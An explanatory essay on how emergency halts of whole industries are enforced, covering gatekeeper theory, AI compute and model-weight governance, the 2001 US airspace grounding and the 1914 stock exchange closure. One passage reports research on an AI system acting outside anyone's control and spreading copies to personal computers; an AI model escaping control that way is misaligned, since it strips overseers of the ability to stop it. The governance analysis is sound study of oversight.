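# Control points and diffuse activity in enforcing industry-wide emergency halts

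## What makes an emergency halt enforceable

An emergency halt is a government order, or an industry decision under government pressure, to stop a whole kind of activity at once, for a limited or open-ended time. On 11 September 2001, for example, the American government ordered civil aircraft to land. Authorities have also tried to shut down banking, share trading, alcohol, file sharing and bitcoin mining. In June 2026, an American export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from every user. Some halts stopped the activity within hours. Others stopped only part of it, or worked for a time and then gradually lost effect.

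Whether an emergency halt can be enforced depends largely on where the activity runs. A control point, or chokepoint, is a person, firm or facility through which much of an activity must pass and which can stop it. A stock exchange is a control point while nearly all share trading takes place on its floor. Diffuse activity, such as brewing beer at home, is carried on by many separate actors who don't need a common facility or anyone's permission. Most industries are a mixture of the two, and the mixture shifts after a halt order because people look for ways around it. Substitution is the return of halted activity by another route, in another place or under another operator.

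A control point is of little use unless someone there has the power to stop the activity and a reason to do so. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez treats stopping as an institutional practice and asks four questions about any stop: what can technically interrupt the activity, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Even an escalator's stop button can fail because nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

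Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that stayed in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop looked possible but never came, the missing element was usually legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and technical capacity for vehicles and robots. This split is suggestive at best, because whether a stop was possible is a matter of judgement, and language models made that judgement. It fits the intuition that a halt needs both a workable place to intervene and a person there who has to obey.

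### Gatekeepers

The theory of enforcing rules through such people developed from work on fraud. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers, liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. Kraakman called this gatekeeper liability, and it applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. If a company cannot sell shares without an auditor's signature, an auditor who refuses to sign blocks a dishonest sale even if the police have not found the fraud. The state can then watch a modest number of auditors instead of every company in the country.

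Kraakman set four conditions for this to be worth doing, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, reproduces:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to block it. If they had enough, the law would add nothing.
- Gatekeepers "can and will prevent misconduct reliably", whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
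- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also weighed the cost to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper on guard against crooks becomes harder for everyone else to deal with.

An emergency halt is an unusual case for gatekeeper theory because the activity was often legal the day before, which makes detection easier. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who refuse to deal with people who fail a simple test, and chaperones, who supervise a client through a long relationship. A blanket halt needs only a bouncer who turns everyone away. A closed exchange, for example, does not have to tell honest trades from dishonest ones. But nearly everyone it turns away is innocent, so harm to third parties becomes the halt's main drawback and grows each day. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet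 information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people subject to gatekeeping only as possible wrongdoers and neglects their rights. The objection was about the internet, but it applies more strongly to a halt that shuts out everyone.

Gatekeepers' willingness to enforce a halt is a weaker point. As Laidlaw observes, gatekeepers usually do not profit from the misconduct they could prevent, and that is a large part of their appeal to regulators. An industry-wide halt removes this advantage, because an exchange earns its money from the trades it has to refuse. Gatekeepers' incentives are poor even in ordinary corporate law. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists among the known flaws that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they must monitor, and that they may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing. But compliance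 with a halt is easier to check, because anyone can see whether an exchange is open, while a careless audit may stay hidden for years.

The condition about market alternatives probably matters most for halts, because a gatekeeper does not stop its customers for long if they can switch to another.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some activities depend on so few control points. New members of a network tend to connect to those that already have the most connections, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, served about 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), if its own laws and agencies allow it. The United States could oblige internet companies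 to hand over data, but according to Farrell and Newman it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries out of the network. Some markets, such as international oil trading, have no hub because they are too varied to have a single point of control.

### A rough estimate

Some simple arithmetic helps in comparing one halt with another. It is an illustration and not an established model:

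share stopped = c × r × (1 − s)

Here c is the share of the activity that passes through control points, r is the share of those points that comply, and s is the share of the stopped activity that resumes by another route.

In a hypothetical industry, 95 per cent of the activity runs through a few hundred licensed facilities. If 99 per cent of the facilities obey a halt order and 2 per cent of the activity they stop resumes elsewhere, the order stops about 92 per cent of all activity (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98). In a second hypothetical trade, only 40 per cent of sales go through licensed shops. If 90 per cent of the shops obey and half of the lost sales reappear elsewhere, the order stops 18 per cent of sales (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.50), so more than four-fifths of the trade continues even though most licensed shops obey.

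Because the three terms multiply, the total can't exceed the lowest of them. In the invented retail trade, making every shop comply would raise the share stopped only from 18 to 20 per cent. Even with full compliance and no substitution, the halt could stop at most the 40 per cent that passes through the shops. A government there would gain little from harsher penalties on shopkeepers and would do better to focus on the other 60 per cent.

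The estimate is crude in at least two ways. It counts control points as if they were all the same size, so one large defector would make it unreliable. It also treats compliance and substitution as separate, although customers of the facilities that halt often move to one that defies the order.

The length of a halt matters mainly because s usually grows over time. On the first day few people have an alternative ready. Within weeks they have found the ones that exist, and over years they can build new ones. If substitution in the well-controlled industry rose from 2 per cent to 30 per cent, the share stopped would fall from 92 to 66 per cent even if no facility broke the halt. Control points that are good enough for a three-day halt can therefore be hopeless for a ten-year one. Farrell and Newman describe the same process among states. When the United States moved to cut the Chinese telecoms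 firm ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip makers, and Western threats to shut Russia out of SWIFT made Russia interested in other payment systems. In 2019 these were mostly intentions, and Farrell and Newman thought that established networks resist change in the short to medium term. As a rule of thumb, they say members stay in a network until staying is worse for them than leaving. Substitution can shrink again if the authorities find and close the new routes, but each closure takes more enforcement.

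### Flows, stocks and leaks

The estimate works best for a flow, meaning activity that has to pass the gate each time it happens. Tomorrow's flights still need a runway and next week's payments still need a bank, so closing the gate stops them. A bottle in a cellar or a song on a hard drive has already been through the gate. To recall such a dispersed stock, the authorities have to find the holders one by one, even if every bottle came from the same distillery, so c is close to zero.

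Bottles run out as people drink them, but playing a song does not use up the file, and every holder can make more copies. Zittrain noted that the newer file-sharing programs of 2006 had no central service for a court to shut, and that a legal defeat for one distributor made no practical difference to the use of such software. He expected regulators to turn next to software developers and ask them for programs that someone could recall or alter after users had obtained them. Such a program needs continuing permission to run, so its use again depends on a flow that can be cut off.

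How much incomplete compliance matters depends on the aim of the halt. If the aim is to reduce the electricity an industry uses, stopping 92 per cent of the industry achieves roughly 92 per cent of the aim. Other aims fail if anything survives. If a government wants nobody to possess a certain file, one remaining copy defeats the aim, because it can be copied a thousand times within a day. Even very high compliance is then not enough. Suppose 100 people hold the file and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 holders, it is about 0.004 per cent.

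### What there is to halt in AI

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and software agents is a large file of numbers, called weights. The think-tank report *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training is the computation that produces them. The developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Inference, or serving, is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both need compute, which means processing power and the chips that supply it. The most important of these chips are accelerators, which are designed for AI calculations and include data-centre graphics processors. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time.

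Compute looks like a promising control point because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make it suitable. Large AI projects are detectable because they often need thousands of chips in one building that uses a lot of power. Owners can deny people access to hardware, officials can measure it, and a few firms dominate key steps in making it. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold.

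Halting training and halting inference require separate measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a set amount of computation by controlling chip factories, the distribution of hardware and users' access to it. Such a pause would prevent new models but leave existing ones running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that if the dangerous system already exists, measures aimed at training lose much of their relevance and the authorities have to restrict inference.

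Whether an emergency halt can stop people from using an existing model depends heavily on who has the weights. With a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer or chosen cloud firms, and users reach the model over the internet. Use of the model is a flow, because each new request must go through the host. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, which creates a stock of copies that anyone with enough hardware can run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas nobody can withdraw all the existing copies of weights that were once open to public download. The same problem arises with a hosted model if someone steals its weights and posts them.

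Cloud firms are the nearest thing AI has to Kraakman's gatekeepers. *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government make these firms verify their customers, much as money-laundering rules require of banks, and adds that the firms which rent out chips for training also handle inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can already suspend an account, but the customer can move to a provider in a laxer country, a form of substitution that raises s. They also cannot reach machines on a customer's own premises, which puts a ceiling on c. *Beyond Training* also reports a broader objection from Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make this kind of control partly obsolete, because running them does not depend on a few cloud providers.

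Barnett and colleagues also consider the worst case, an AI system acting outside anyone's control. They think shutting it down would be relatively straightforward if it runs only in data centres. If copies have spread across personal computers, they are unsure that a shutdown is technically feasible. The last resorts they suggest for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

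## Grounding civil aircraft on 11 September 2001

Few industries have been as easy to halt as US airlines were in 2001, because every airliner over the country flew on instructions from controllers in a single system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran that system, also licensed the pilots and the airlines. Twenty-two regional centres handled traffic between airports, and a national Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed the overall flow. On 11 September, after hijackers began crashing airliners into buildings, officials in these centres stopped nearly all civil flying in about three hours.

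### From regional stops to an empty sky

The first orders were regional. Hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 a.m. Eastern time. According to staff findings read at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), the Boston centre then stopped departures from every airport in its area. At about 9:05 the New York centre declared "ATC zero", meaning no aircraft could take off, land or pass through its airspace. An autumn 2001 article that the trade magazine AIN (2007) later reposted puts New York's spoken order at 9:06. A written version at 9:08 also held back flights leaving the Washington and Cleveland areas for New York.

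By 9:25 the Command Center knew that a third airliner was missing and that one of the hijackers had spoken of having "some planes". A manager asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The Command Center ordered one while the executives were still discussing it. At 9:42 its staff learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager, then told all FAA facilities to have every airborne aircraft land at the nearest airport. Jane Garvey, the head of the FAA, later told Congress that this order came at 9:45.

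AIN lists the written orders that followed: a ground stop at 9:29, a notice closing all civil airports at 10:39 and a further advisory at 11:06. The last, Advisory 036, suspended operations throughout the national airspace, though AIN could not tell how it differed from the earlier orders. According to Dwyre's *Shutting Down the Sky*, which is based on FAA records, the sky was clear of commercial and private flights at 12:16 p.m.

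AIN gives the official end time as 2:16 p.m. and then objects that field reports put the last landing "as late as" 2:07. The objection makes sense only if the official time was earlier than 2:07, so 2:16 is probably a mistake for 12:16. The 2:07 landing is harder to dismiss, and a few aircraft may have landed after the official end.

Several people received credit for these decisions. The Department of Transportation at first named its secretary, Norman Mineta, as the source of the 9:25 order. Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World* credited Garvey and assumed that the White House had agreed. The Commission's staff had better evidence than either in the recorded calls, and found that the Command Center had acted while headquarters was still talking. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy head, testified that people at the department were reaching the same conclusion at the same time,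 which may explain the competing claims.

A commissioner suggested to Sliney that he had lacked the authority to make the two decisions. Sliney replied that he had the authority because he was responsible for the safe and efficient operation of the airspace, and he called the national ground stop a natural extension of the regional ones. Belger agreed, noting that the Command Center made ground-stop decisions every day, though never on that scale. The order to land was not a routine decision of this kind. Sliney gave it on the advice of the supervisors and specialists around him, and nobody in the FAA reprimanded him.

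The same office also mishandled a request from the Boston centre to warn pilots nationwide to tighten cockpit security. The 9/11 Commission staff found no evidence that the office's managers told any centre to issue the warning, and Sliney testified that the request never reached him.

### Did anyone invoke SCATANA?

In a popular version of the story, told for instance by the website Unremembered History, Sliney cleared the skies by invoking an emergency plan called SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids). The plan dated from 1971 and was for responding to an attack on North America. It provided for shutting down navigation aids so that enemy aircraft and missiles could not use them.

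Sliney had no power to start SCATANA, because the Code of Federal Regulations required a military authority to direct the FAA's regional centres to implement it. The centres would then order pilots flying by sight to land and file a flight plan, and a wartime priority list would determine who could fly. AIN thought FAA officials probably did not know the plan existed. The agency retrieved a copy from its archives afterwards.

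Whether the military invoked SCATANA is harder to establish. The best record is a declassified chat log, published by the National Archives (2001), from the continental region of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. At 11:58 a.m. an officer at the region's headquarters wrote to the subordinate sectors that SCATANA "has been ordered". At 1:20 p.m. a message from the same desk described it as "in place".

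Scott (2002), in *Command Cells Speed Airspace Reactivation*, reports the opposite. Scott interviewed officers from a small military and FAA office next to the Command Center. They had received a directive in which NORAD's headquarters stated that SCATANA "is not implemented" but that NORAD was using the plan's priority codes to approve flights. Six days after the attacks, The Register (2001) also reported that the emergency provisions appeared not to have taken effect.

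The two records can be reconciled. Two minutes after the 1:20 message, another officer logged that the Pentagon's command centre was approving flight plans, which matches the limited arrangement Scott describes. Most likely NORAD began using part of SCATANA at about noon, officers called that part "SCATANA", and the directive cleared up the confusion. Scott gives no time for the directive, so the order of events is partly a guess.

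Neither record supports the popular version. SCATANA first appears in the log more than two hours after Sliney ordered aircraft to land, by which time few were still flying. The priority list mattered for deciding who could take off again.

### Why the pilots landed

The Command Center passed the order to the regional centres, whose controllers radioed it to pilots. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) describes a second route through the airlines, which had representatives in the Command Center at Herndon. The airlines contacted their crews by voice and through ACARS, which sends text messages to cockpits. According to Time, controllers also told pilots to contact their companies. A crew that doubted the order could therefore check it with its airline.

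Pilots had little to gain by refusing. Controllers talked to them constantly and would have seen a disobedient airliner on radar, and its captain would have risked losing their licence. An airliner also carries only hours of fuel and needs a long runway, so every crew was going to land soon at one of a limited number of airports. For most airline flights, the first suitable airport was the planned destination. Only three Southwest aircraft landed elsewhere, although Continental took a stricter line and ordered 100 diversions. Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers must act reliably whatever alternatives the market offers was easy to meet, since no rival air traffic service existed.

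Airlines had obeyed similar orders before without a visible emergency, though the emergency in 2001 must have helped. Each year from 1960 to 1962, NORAD and the Strategic Air Command held an air-defence exercise called Sky Shield, for which the government grounded civil aircraft across Canada and nearly all of the United States for five to twelve hours. The 1961 exercise cancelled 2,900 airline flights and affected 125,000 passengers. The airlines had more than two months' notice, so the FAA later described the 2001 grounding as the first unplanned one.

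The halt worked on pilots who followed instructions, but it could not control the hijackers who had prompted it. Hijackers took over United Flight 93 at 9:28, three minutes after the national ground stop, and the aircraft stayed in the air for about twenty minutes after the order to land. The halt made aircraft that did not respond easier to identify, though the process was still slow. *Time* reports that at one point the FAA could not account for seven aircraft. Four turned out to be the ones that had crashed, and tracing the other three took another hour and a half.

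### How many aircraft were in the air

Published counts of the aircraft aloft differ by several hundred. AIN traces three of them:

- About 4,300 was an early estimate of the airborne "targets", or radar contacts, at the time of the national order.
- Garvey gave Congress the figure of 4,873 on 21 September. It covered aircraft under instrument flight rules, whose pilots file a flight plan and follow controllers' instructions, and left out aircraft flying by sight.
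- A later FAA statement gave 4,546 as the total of airborne targets when the national order went out.

Garvey's figure is larger than the supposed total even though it leaves out a class of flights, so the two cannot be counts of the same aircraft at the same moment. Garvey may have included flights that had not yet taken off, or used a count from a different minute, but AIN does not explain the gap. Of the three figures, 4,546 is the best for aircraft in the air, because it is a later correction and is for a stated moment. It also agrees with the figure of about 4,500 given by the Commission's staff and by the FAA's historian, Kraus, in *Looking Back on 9/11*.

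Even that total probably missed some small aircraft. Sliney told the Commission that terrain can hide a low-flying aircraft from radar. Nobody knows how many private pilots were flying low over the countryside that morning, or how quickly they heard the news.

### Small aircraft and private fields

Private flying was much more diffuse. The United States had about 200,000 aircraft in general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, from business jets to two-seat trainers. It had 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without one. A pilot flying by sight from a grass strip could take off without speaking to a controller, and officials admitted on the first afternoon that such take-offs would be difficult to prevent.

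News of the rules also travelled slowly, so some pilots could easily have broken them by mistake. Few people could load the FAA's website because of heavy traffic, and when it recovered on 13 September, its airport pages still showed no delays because nobody had updated them. The National Business Aviation Association emailed bulletins, but they arrived up to four hours late, when the rules could change within two. According to Parachutist's *One Silent Weekend*, owners of small parachuting centres relied on memos that their national association posted online.

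Known violations were few, although the record is incomplete. On 12 September two F-16 fighters escorted a Cessna 185 to the ground near Martinsburg, West Virginia, and AIN mentions unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. After the FAA began allowing some flights again, some private operators gave controllers false callsigns to get around the restrictions. The Command Center warned that fighters would escort unauthorised aircraft down and hinted at harsher consequences.

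Other intruders got away. The National Archives' *Operation NOBLE EAGLE Summary* (2001) records that two F-16s took off on the night of 15 September after a report of three unidentified helicopters near the Oconee nuclear power plant in South Carolina. The fighters and a radar aircraft found the helicopters just before midnight but lost them 23 minutes later. Military aircraft then patrolled over the plant until daylight while local police investigated.

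Officials cleared the sky of airliners with telephone calls and radio messages. Watching for stray light aircraft and further attacks was more expensive. Within about two days, the military had fighters patrolling some twenty cities, and by 14 September it had at least 100 more waiting on runways. The empty sky made the work easier, since any unexplained contact was suspicious.

### Diversions to Canada

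American officials did not want more airliners entering the country from overseas, but some were already over the ocean. At 10:21 Garvey ordered the incoming flights diverted. European airlines recalled some of theirs, including seven of Air France's, but flights already close to North America lacked the fuel to go back. Most of these went to Canada. Within two weeks of the attacks, AIN had counted 120 diverted flights, while *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, gives about 235 international flights landing in Canada. The second figure is retrospective and probably more complete.

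Canada also closed its own airspace to ordinary traffic once these aircraft and its domestic flights had landed. American officials could shut their border to aircraft in flight only because Canada let those aircraft land. If Canada had refused, the FAA would have had to admit the flights it feared or let some of them run out of fuel.

### The reopening

Exemptions began almost at once. Time reports that the FAA let military and police flights resume at 10:31, before the grounding was complete. That afternoon NORAD's continental region sent its sectors many notices of approved flights, including aircraft carrying FBI officials and the governor of New York. In one message in the National Archives log, the region asked the sectors to acknowledge the flights so that nobody would scramble fighters against them or shoot them down.

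Scott writes that for about three days, every flight except military, police, medical and firefighting flights needed approval through the small office beside the Command Center. Its staff of reservists and FAA specialists dealt with a Treasury request for 200 flights to carry about $25 billion in cash to financial institutions. They also handled helicopter flights needed to bring workers off oil rigs before a storm.

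Airports reopened once they had passed a security check, much as banks had reopened by licence after the bank holiday of 1933. A day-by-day list in AIN (2007), together with the magazine's earlier report, gives this order:

| Kind of flight | When it could resume |
|---|---|
| Diverted airliners finishing their journeys | 12 September |
| Airline flights | 13 September, 11 a.m., from approved airports |
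| Private flights under instrument rules | 14 September, with exclusion zones around New York and Washington |
| Crop dusters | 14 September; grounded again on 16 September; resumed on 18 September away from the busiest airports |
| Private flights by sight | Still banned on 18 September, except in Alaska |

The flights that controllers could follow most closely resumed first. On 13 September, Mineta announced that private aircraft could return together with the airlines, but he reversed this within hours because the FBI and the CIA objected. The government grounded crop dusters a second time after the FAA disclosed what it considered credible threats that someone might use them to spread chemicals. Private pilots who flew by sight faced the longest ban of the main groups, at least a week, although the authorities were least able to enforce it on them.

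### Costs and the length of the halt

The airlines recovered slowly. By the end of Friday, 14 September, they and the cargo carriers had operated 9,822 flights since the reopening, about a quarter of the number on one ordinary weekday. A week after the attacks, only 60 per cent of commercial flights had resumed. Continental announced 12,000 job cuts and US Airways 11,000. Midway Airlines, already in bankruptcy protection, closed for good. Within two days of the attacks, members of the House of Representatives had introduced a $15 billion rescue bill for the passenger airlines.

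The halt caused only part of this damage. Passengers were also afraid to fly, and new security checks slowed the flights that did leave. On 18 September, the first Delta shuttle of the day between Washington and New York carried four people. No one can cleanly separate the cost of the two-day closure from the cost of the attacks, but a grounded airline loses nearly all its income and still has to pay many of its bills.

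The government could probably have enforced a much longer grounding of the airlines, because airliners are hard to hide and an airline cannot build a second air traffic system in a month. Travellers who found other transport mostly went by land, which did not put aircraft back in the air. Amtrak carried nearly twice its usual load on the first evening, and Southwest chartered buses. Evasion did not force the government to end the airline halt, so the episode offers no direct evidence of when compliance would have broken down.

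The grounding gives some idea of the pressure that would have built up during a longer halt. Within a week, the business aviation association had asked its members to lobby Congress and the White House, and crop growers were predicting disease and shortages if crop dusters stayed on the ground. Each exemption also gave officials more flights to check and made it easier for violators to pose as exempt flights. Some private pilots were using false callsigns within days. Pilots who landed willingly on the first morning, while the attacks were still under way, might have been less willing to stay grounded after a month without pay.

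## Closing the stock exchange in 1914 and the banks in 1933

In 2001, American airliners were flying again within two days, before anyone had time to find a way around the grounding. The New York Stock Exchange stayed shut for four and a half months in 1914, and within two weeks brokers were trading its listed shares on the street behind the building. In March 1933 the federal government closed every bank in the country for at least a week. That halt was much tighter than the exchange's closure, but people could not have lived with it for four months.

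### Why the Exchange closed

As the European powers went to war at the end of July 1914, European investors wanted to sell their American shares and bonds. The United States was on the gold standard, so banks had to exchange dollars for a fixed weight of gold. An investor in Paris could sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange, receive a cheque on an American bank and demand gold to ship home. In *The New York Stock Exchange in the Crisis of 1914*, the Exchange's president, Henry Noble (1915), recalled that people on Wall Street often compared the situation to foreigners being about to start a run on Uncle Sam's bank, with the Exchange as the teller's window.

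Other exchanges closed one after another that week. London closed on the morning of Friday, 31 July, leaving New York as the last large market where frightened investors could sell. Prices there had fallen about 8 per cent on Thursday. The Exchange's governing committee met at nine on Friday morning. No contract was valid until an employee rang a gong on the trading floor at ten, and he had been told to wait for Noble's personal order. The committee voted by a large majority to close the Exchange until further notice, and finished at four minutes to ten.

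Noble insisted that the Exchange had closed itself without outside help or compulsion. The economist William Silber (2003), in *Birth of the Federal Reserve*, disagrees, citing the 1931 autobiography of William McAdoo, who was Treasury secretary in 1914. According to McAdoo, the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. told the Exchange at 9:30 that morning that the Treasury suggested closing. Noble and McAdoo each had an interest in his own version. Noble was arguing against government control of the Exchange, and McAdoo was describing a personal success seventeen years later. Large brokerage firms had been sending Noble telegrams since Thursday evening to demand a closure, so McAdoo was probably recommending what most of the committee already wanted.

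The brokers gave up their commissions by closing the exchange, but they had more to lose by staying open. Noble thought that half an hour of panic selling would have bankrupted brokerage firms across the city.

Silber also questions whether a crash was coming. On the morning of the closure, the smaller Consolidated Stock Exchange opened at 9:30 and traded six stocks before it shut at ten. Two rose, two were unchanged and two fell, with the larger fall being 4.4 per cent. This is weak evidence, because only a few hundred shares of each stock changed hands and European sellers were unlikely to have used that exchange. McAdoo also wanted to keep gold in the country, because the new central bank, the Federal Reserve, was about to open and by law had to hold gold behind its notes. He could have wanted both to prevent a crash and to protect the gold supply, since heavy foreign selling would have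 lowered prices and drained gold at the same time.

### Closing the other markets

Closing the New York Stock Exchange in 1914 would have achieved little if trading had moved to another market. During the Civil War, an unofficial market that met partly in a basement called the Coal Hole had done more business than the Exchange.

In 1914 nearly all the alternatives closed too. Regional exchanges from Boston to San Francisco voted to shut, as did the Consolidated. The Curb, an outdoor market for unlisted shares, stopped trading, and auctioneers in four cities agreed not to sell securities. Noble and four colleagues, who ran the Exchange during the closure, could discipline its eleven hundred members but had no authority over outsiders, so they relied on the banks to restrain them. Dealers financed much of their stock with borrowed money, and because a bank could demand repayment at short notice,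 few could risk defying the bankers.

Noble's committee worried about prices as much as about sales. Banks had lent heavily to brokers, with shares as security. If the shares fell, the banks would ask for more security or for their money back, and brokers would have to sell, which would push prices down further. Without a new official price, the banks could keep valuing the shares at their 30 July closing prices. On 3 August the committee told members that if they absolutely had to trade, they should do it quietly and keep the price out of print.

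When the exchange closed, brokers had not yet delivered roughly $100 million of stock they had sold on 30 July. The committee suspended delivery so that nobody would go bankrupt for lack of cash to pay, and members voluntarily settled nearly all of these trades by 22 September. On 4 August a group of firms warned that $40 million to $50 million of securities, already sold by Europeans, would arrive by ship that week. The true amount was about $20 million, most of it not yet shipped, and the committee got the firms to cable Europe and stop further shipments.

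### Trading on New Street

The first attempt at a substitute for the closed Exchange was an "Emergency Stock Market", advertised in the New York Times on 3 August over the signature of the New York Curb. The Curb's chairman disowned the advertisement the next morning. A few men then began loitering on New Street, behind the Exchange. One member of Noble's committee joked that the outside market consisted of "four boys and a dog", but by 11 August it was large enough to worry the committee, and it soon became a crowd that traded from ten until three.

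At its height New Street had about 35 brokers, who dealt for cash only. *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* (Silber 2003) cites a newspaper estimate that they traded 8,000 to 12,000 shares a day from September to November, and about 40,000 on several days in October. The same stocks had averaged about 250,000 shares a day on the Exchange in the month before it closed. New Street therefore replaced about 3 to 5 per cent of normal trading on an average day and about 16 per cent on its busiest days. The average-day figure is a low value for s in the estimate of how much a halt stops.

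The Exchange worked hard to keep the New Street market that small. It forbade members to trade there and, from 11 August, to handle deliveries and payments for people who did. It left New Street's prices off its ticker, the telegraph service that printed each sale, and urged banks to ignore them when valuing the shares that secured their loans. Noble asked newspapers not to print the prices. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Commercial and Financial Chronicle complied, apart from an occasional report.

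The Morning Telegraph, a theatre and racing newspaper, printed tables of New Street quotations anyway. It could do so because it did not depend on Wall Street for stories or advertising. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *The Data the NYSE Didn't Want People to See, 1914* (2014), the Telegraph also eventually gave in to pressure and stopped printing them after late October.

Noble tolerated the street market on New Street because it let people in urgent need of money sell their shares. He feared that a complete ban might cause "some kind of an explosion", and later thought the market had done more good than harm. McAdoo left it alone too. In an interview with Sternbusiness, the magazine of New York University's business school, Silber said that investors who could trade somewhere were less likely to clamour for the Exchange to reopen. Europeans found it difficult to sell in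 a cash market without the usual clearing facilities, so little gold left the country through New Street. The closure could therefore do what McAdoo wanted even though Americans were still trading.

### What Silber found in the New Street prices

Dealers quote two prices for a share: the bid, at which they will buy it, and the higher ask, at which they will sell it. The gap between them, called the spread, is a cost to everyone who trades, and it is usually narrow where shares are easy to sell. In the records of Noble's committee, Silber found clippings of the Morning Telegraph's quotations for 28 days between 25 August and 26 October. Silber kept the 71 stocks that had at least ten days of quotations and usable data from the Exchange. For comparison, he took the spreads on the same stocks during the Exchange's 28 trading days up to 29 July. He calculated each spread as a percentage of the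 midpoint between the two prices:

spread = 100 × (ask − bid) / ((ask + bid) / 2)

A share with a bid of $99 and an ask of $101 has a spread of 2 per cent.

The average spread was 2.47 per cent on New Street and 1.34 per cent on the Exchange. Spreads varied widely between stocks. On New Street, the spread was 0.44 per cent for Reading Railroad and 15.5 per cent for Rumely, whose shares had been hard to trade even before the closure. The Telegraph did not report how many shares a dealer would trade at the quoted price, so a large seller may have received less than that price.

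New Street also competed with an official alternative. From 12 August the Exchange's clearing house matched buyers with sellers, but only at or above the 30 July closing price. The owner of a share worth less than that might wait indefinitely for a buyer. For the average stock in Silber's sample, even the New Street ask was below the 30 July price on about 64 per cent of days, so on those days both buyers and sellers were better off trading on New Street.

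Silber then ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, on 1,816 daily observations. Stocks whose New Street price was far below the clearing house's minimum had narrower spreads, which suggests that traders moved to the street when they had more to gain there. Spreads were also narrower for stocks that had traded heavily before the closure. Silber attributes this to reputation, arguing that traders had few published prices to go by and so relied on what they already knew about which shares were easy to sell.

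Average prices hardly fell in late August, but they were about 2.5 per cent below the 30 July close in September and almost 9 per cent below it in late October. Silber concludes that the Exchange could have reopened at the end of August without the heavy selling that people feared. The prices do not quite prove that, because the Europeans who were expected to sell could hardly use New Street. Silber answers that brokers there would have marked prices down if they had expected heavy European sales. But brokers who expected the Exchange to stay shut had no need to fear those sales yet.

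*More News from New Street* (Bender and Schneider, 2014) added more prices from the nineteen-week closure and linked their recovery to growing confidence among investors. The link is plausible, but rising prices are one of the main signs of confidence, so the two are hard to separate.

### When the Exchange reopened

Accounts give different reopening dates because the Exchange reopened in stages. Bond trading resumed on the floor on 28 November. Trading in a list of stocks with few foreign owners followed on Saturday, 12 December, which is the date Silber uses. All stocks were trading again on Tuesday, 15 December, so that is the better date for a full reopening. The committee kept minimum prices in force until 1 April 1915.

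By then the gold problem had largely gone away. Heavy European buying of American goods was bringing money back across the Atlantic, and a government scheme that insured cargoes against war damage helped. The Federal Reserve Banks had opened on 16 November. In August, Congress had also allowed banks to issue emergency notes, which stopped Americans' demand for cash from turning into a run on the banks. Silber credits those notes more than the closure with ending the crisis.

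The long halt led some brokerage firms to dismiss nearly all their staff, and by May 1915 a relief committee for Wall Street employees had received more than 1,700 applications.

### How cheques settle between banks

Most shareholders could wait a few months to sell, far longer than people could go without the wages and rent money they kept in a bank. During a bank holiday in 1933, depositors could not withdraw cash or pay by cheque.

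A cheque is an instruction to a bank to pay someone. Suppose a tenant with an account at Bank A gives a $50 cheque to a landlord who uses Bank B. Bank B adds $50 to the landlord's account and then has to collect it from Bank A. In large cities, clerks took each day's cheques to a clearing house, exchanged them and worked out how much each bank owed or was owed. If Bank A's customers had written $100,000 of cheques to Bank B's customers, and $90,000 had gone the other way, Bank A owed Bank B only $10,000. With dozens of banks in the clearing house, each one paid or received a single net sum covering its cheques with all the others.

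Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve kept deposits at one of its twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Reserve Bank could settle the $10,000 by moving it from Bank A's balance to Bank B's. It also collected cheques between cities and supplied banks with notes. Many small banks stayed outside the system and cleared their cheques through an account at a larger bank.

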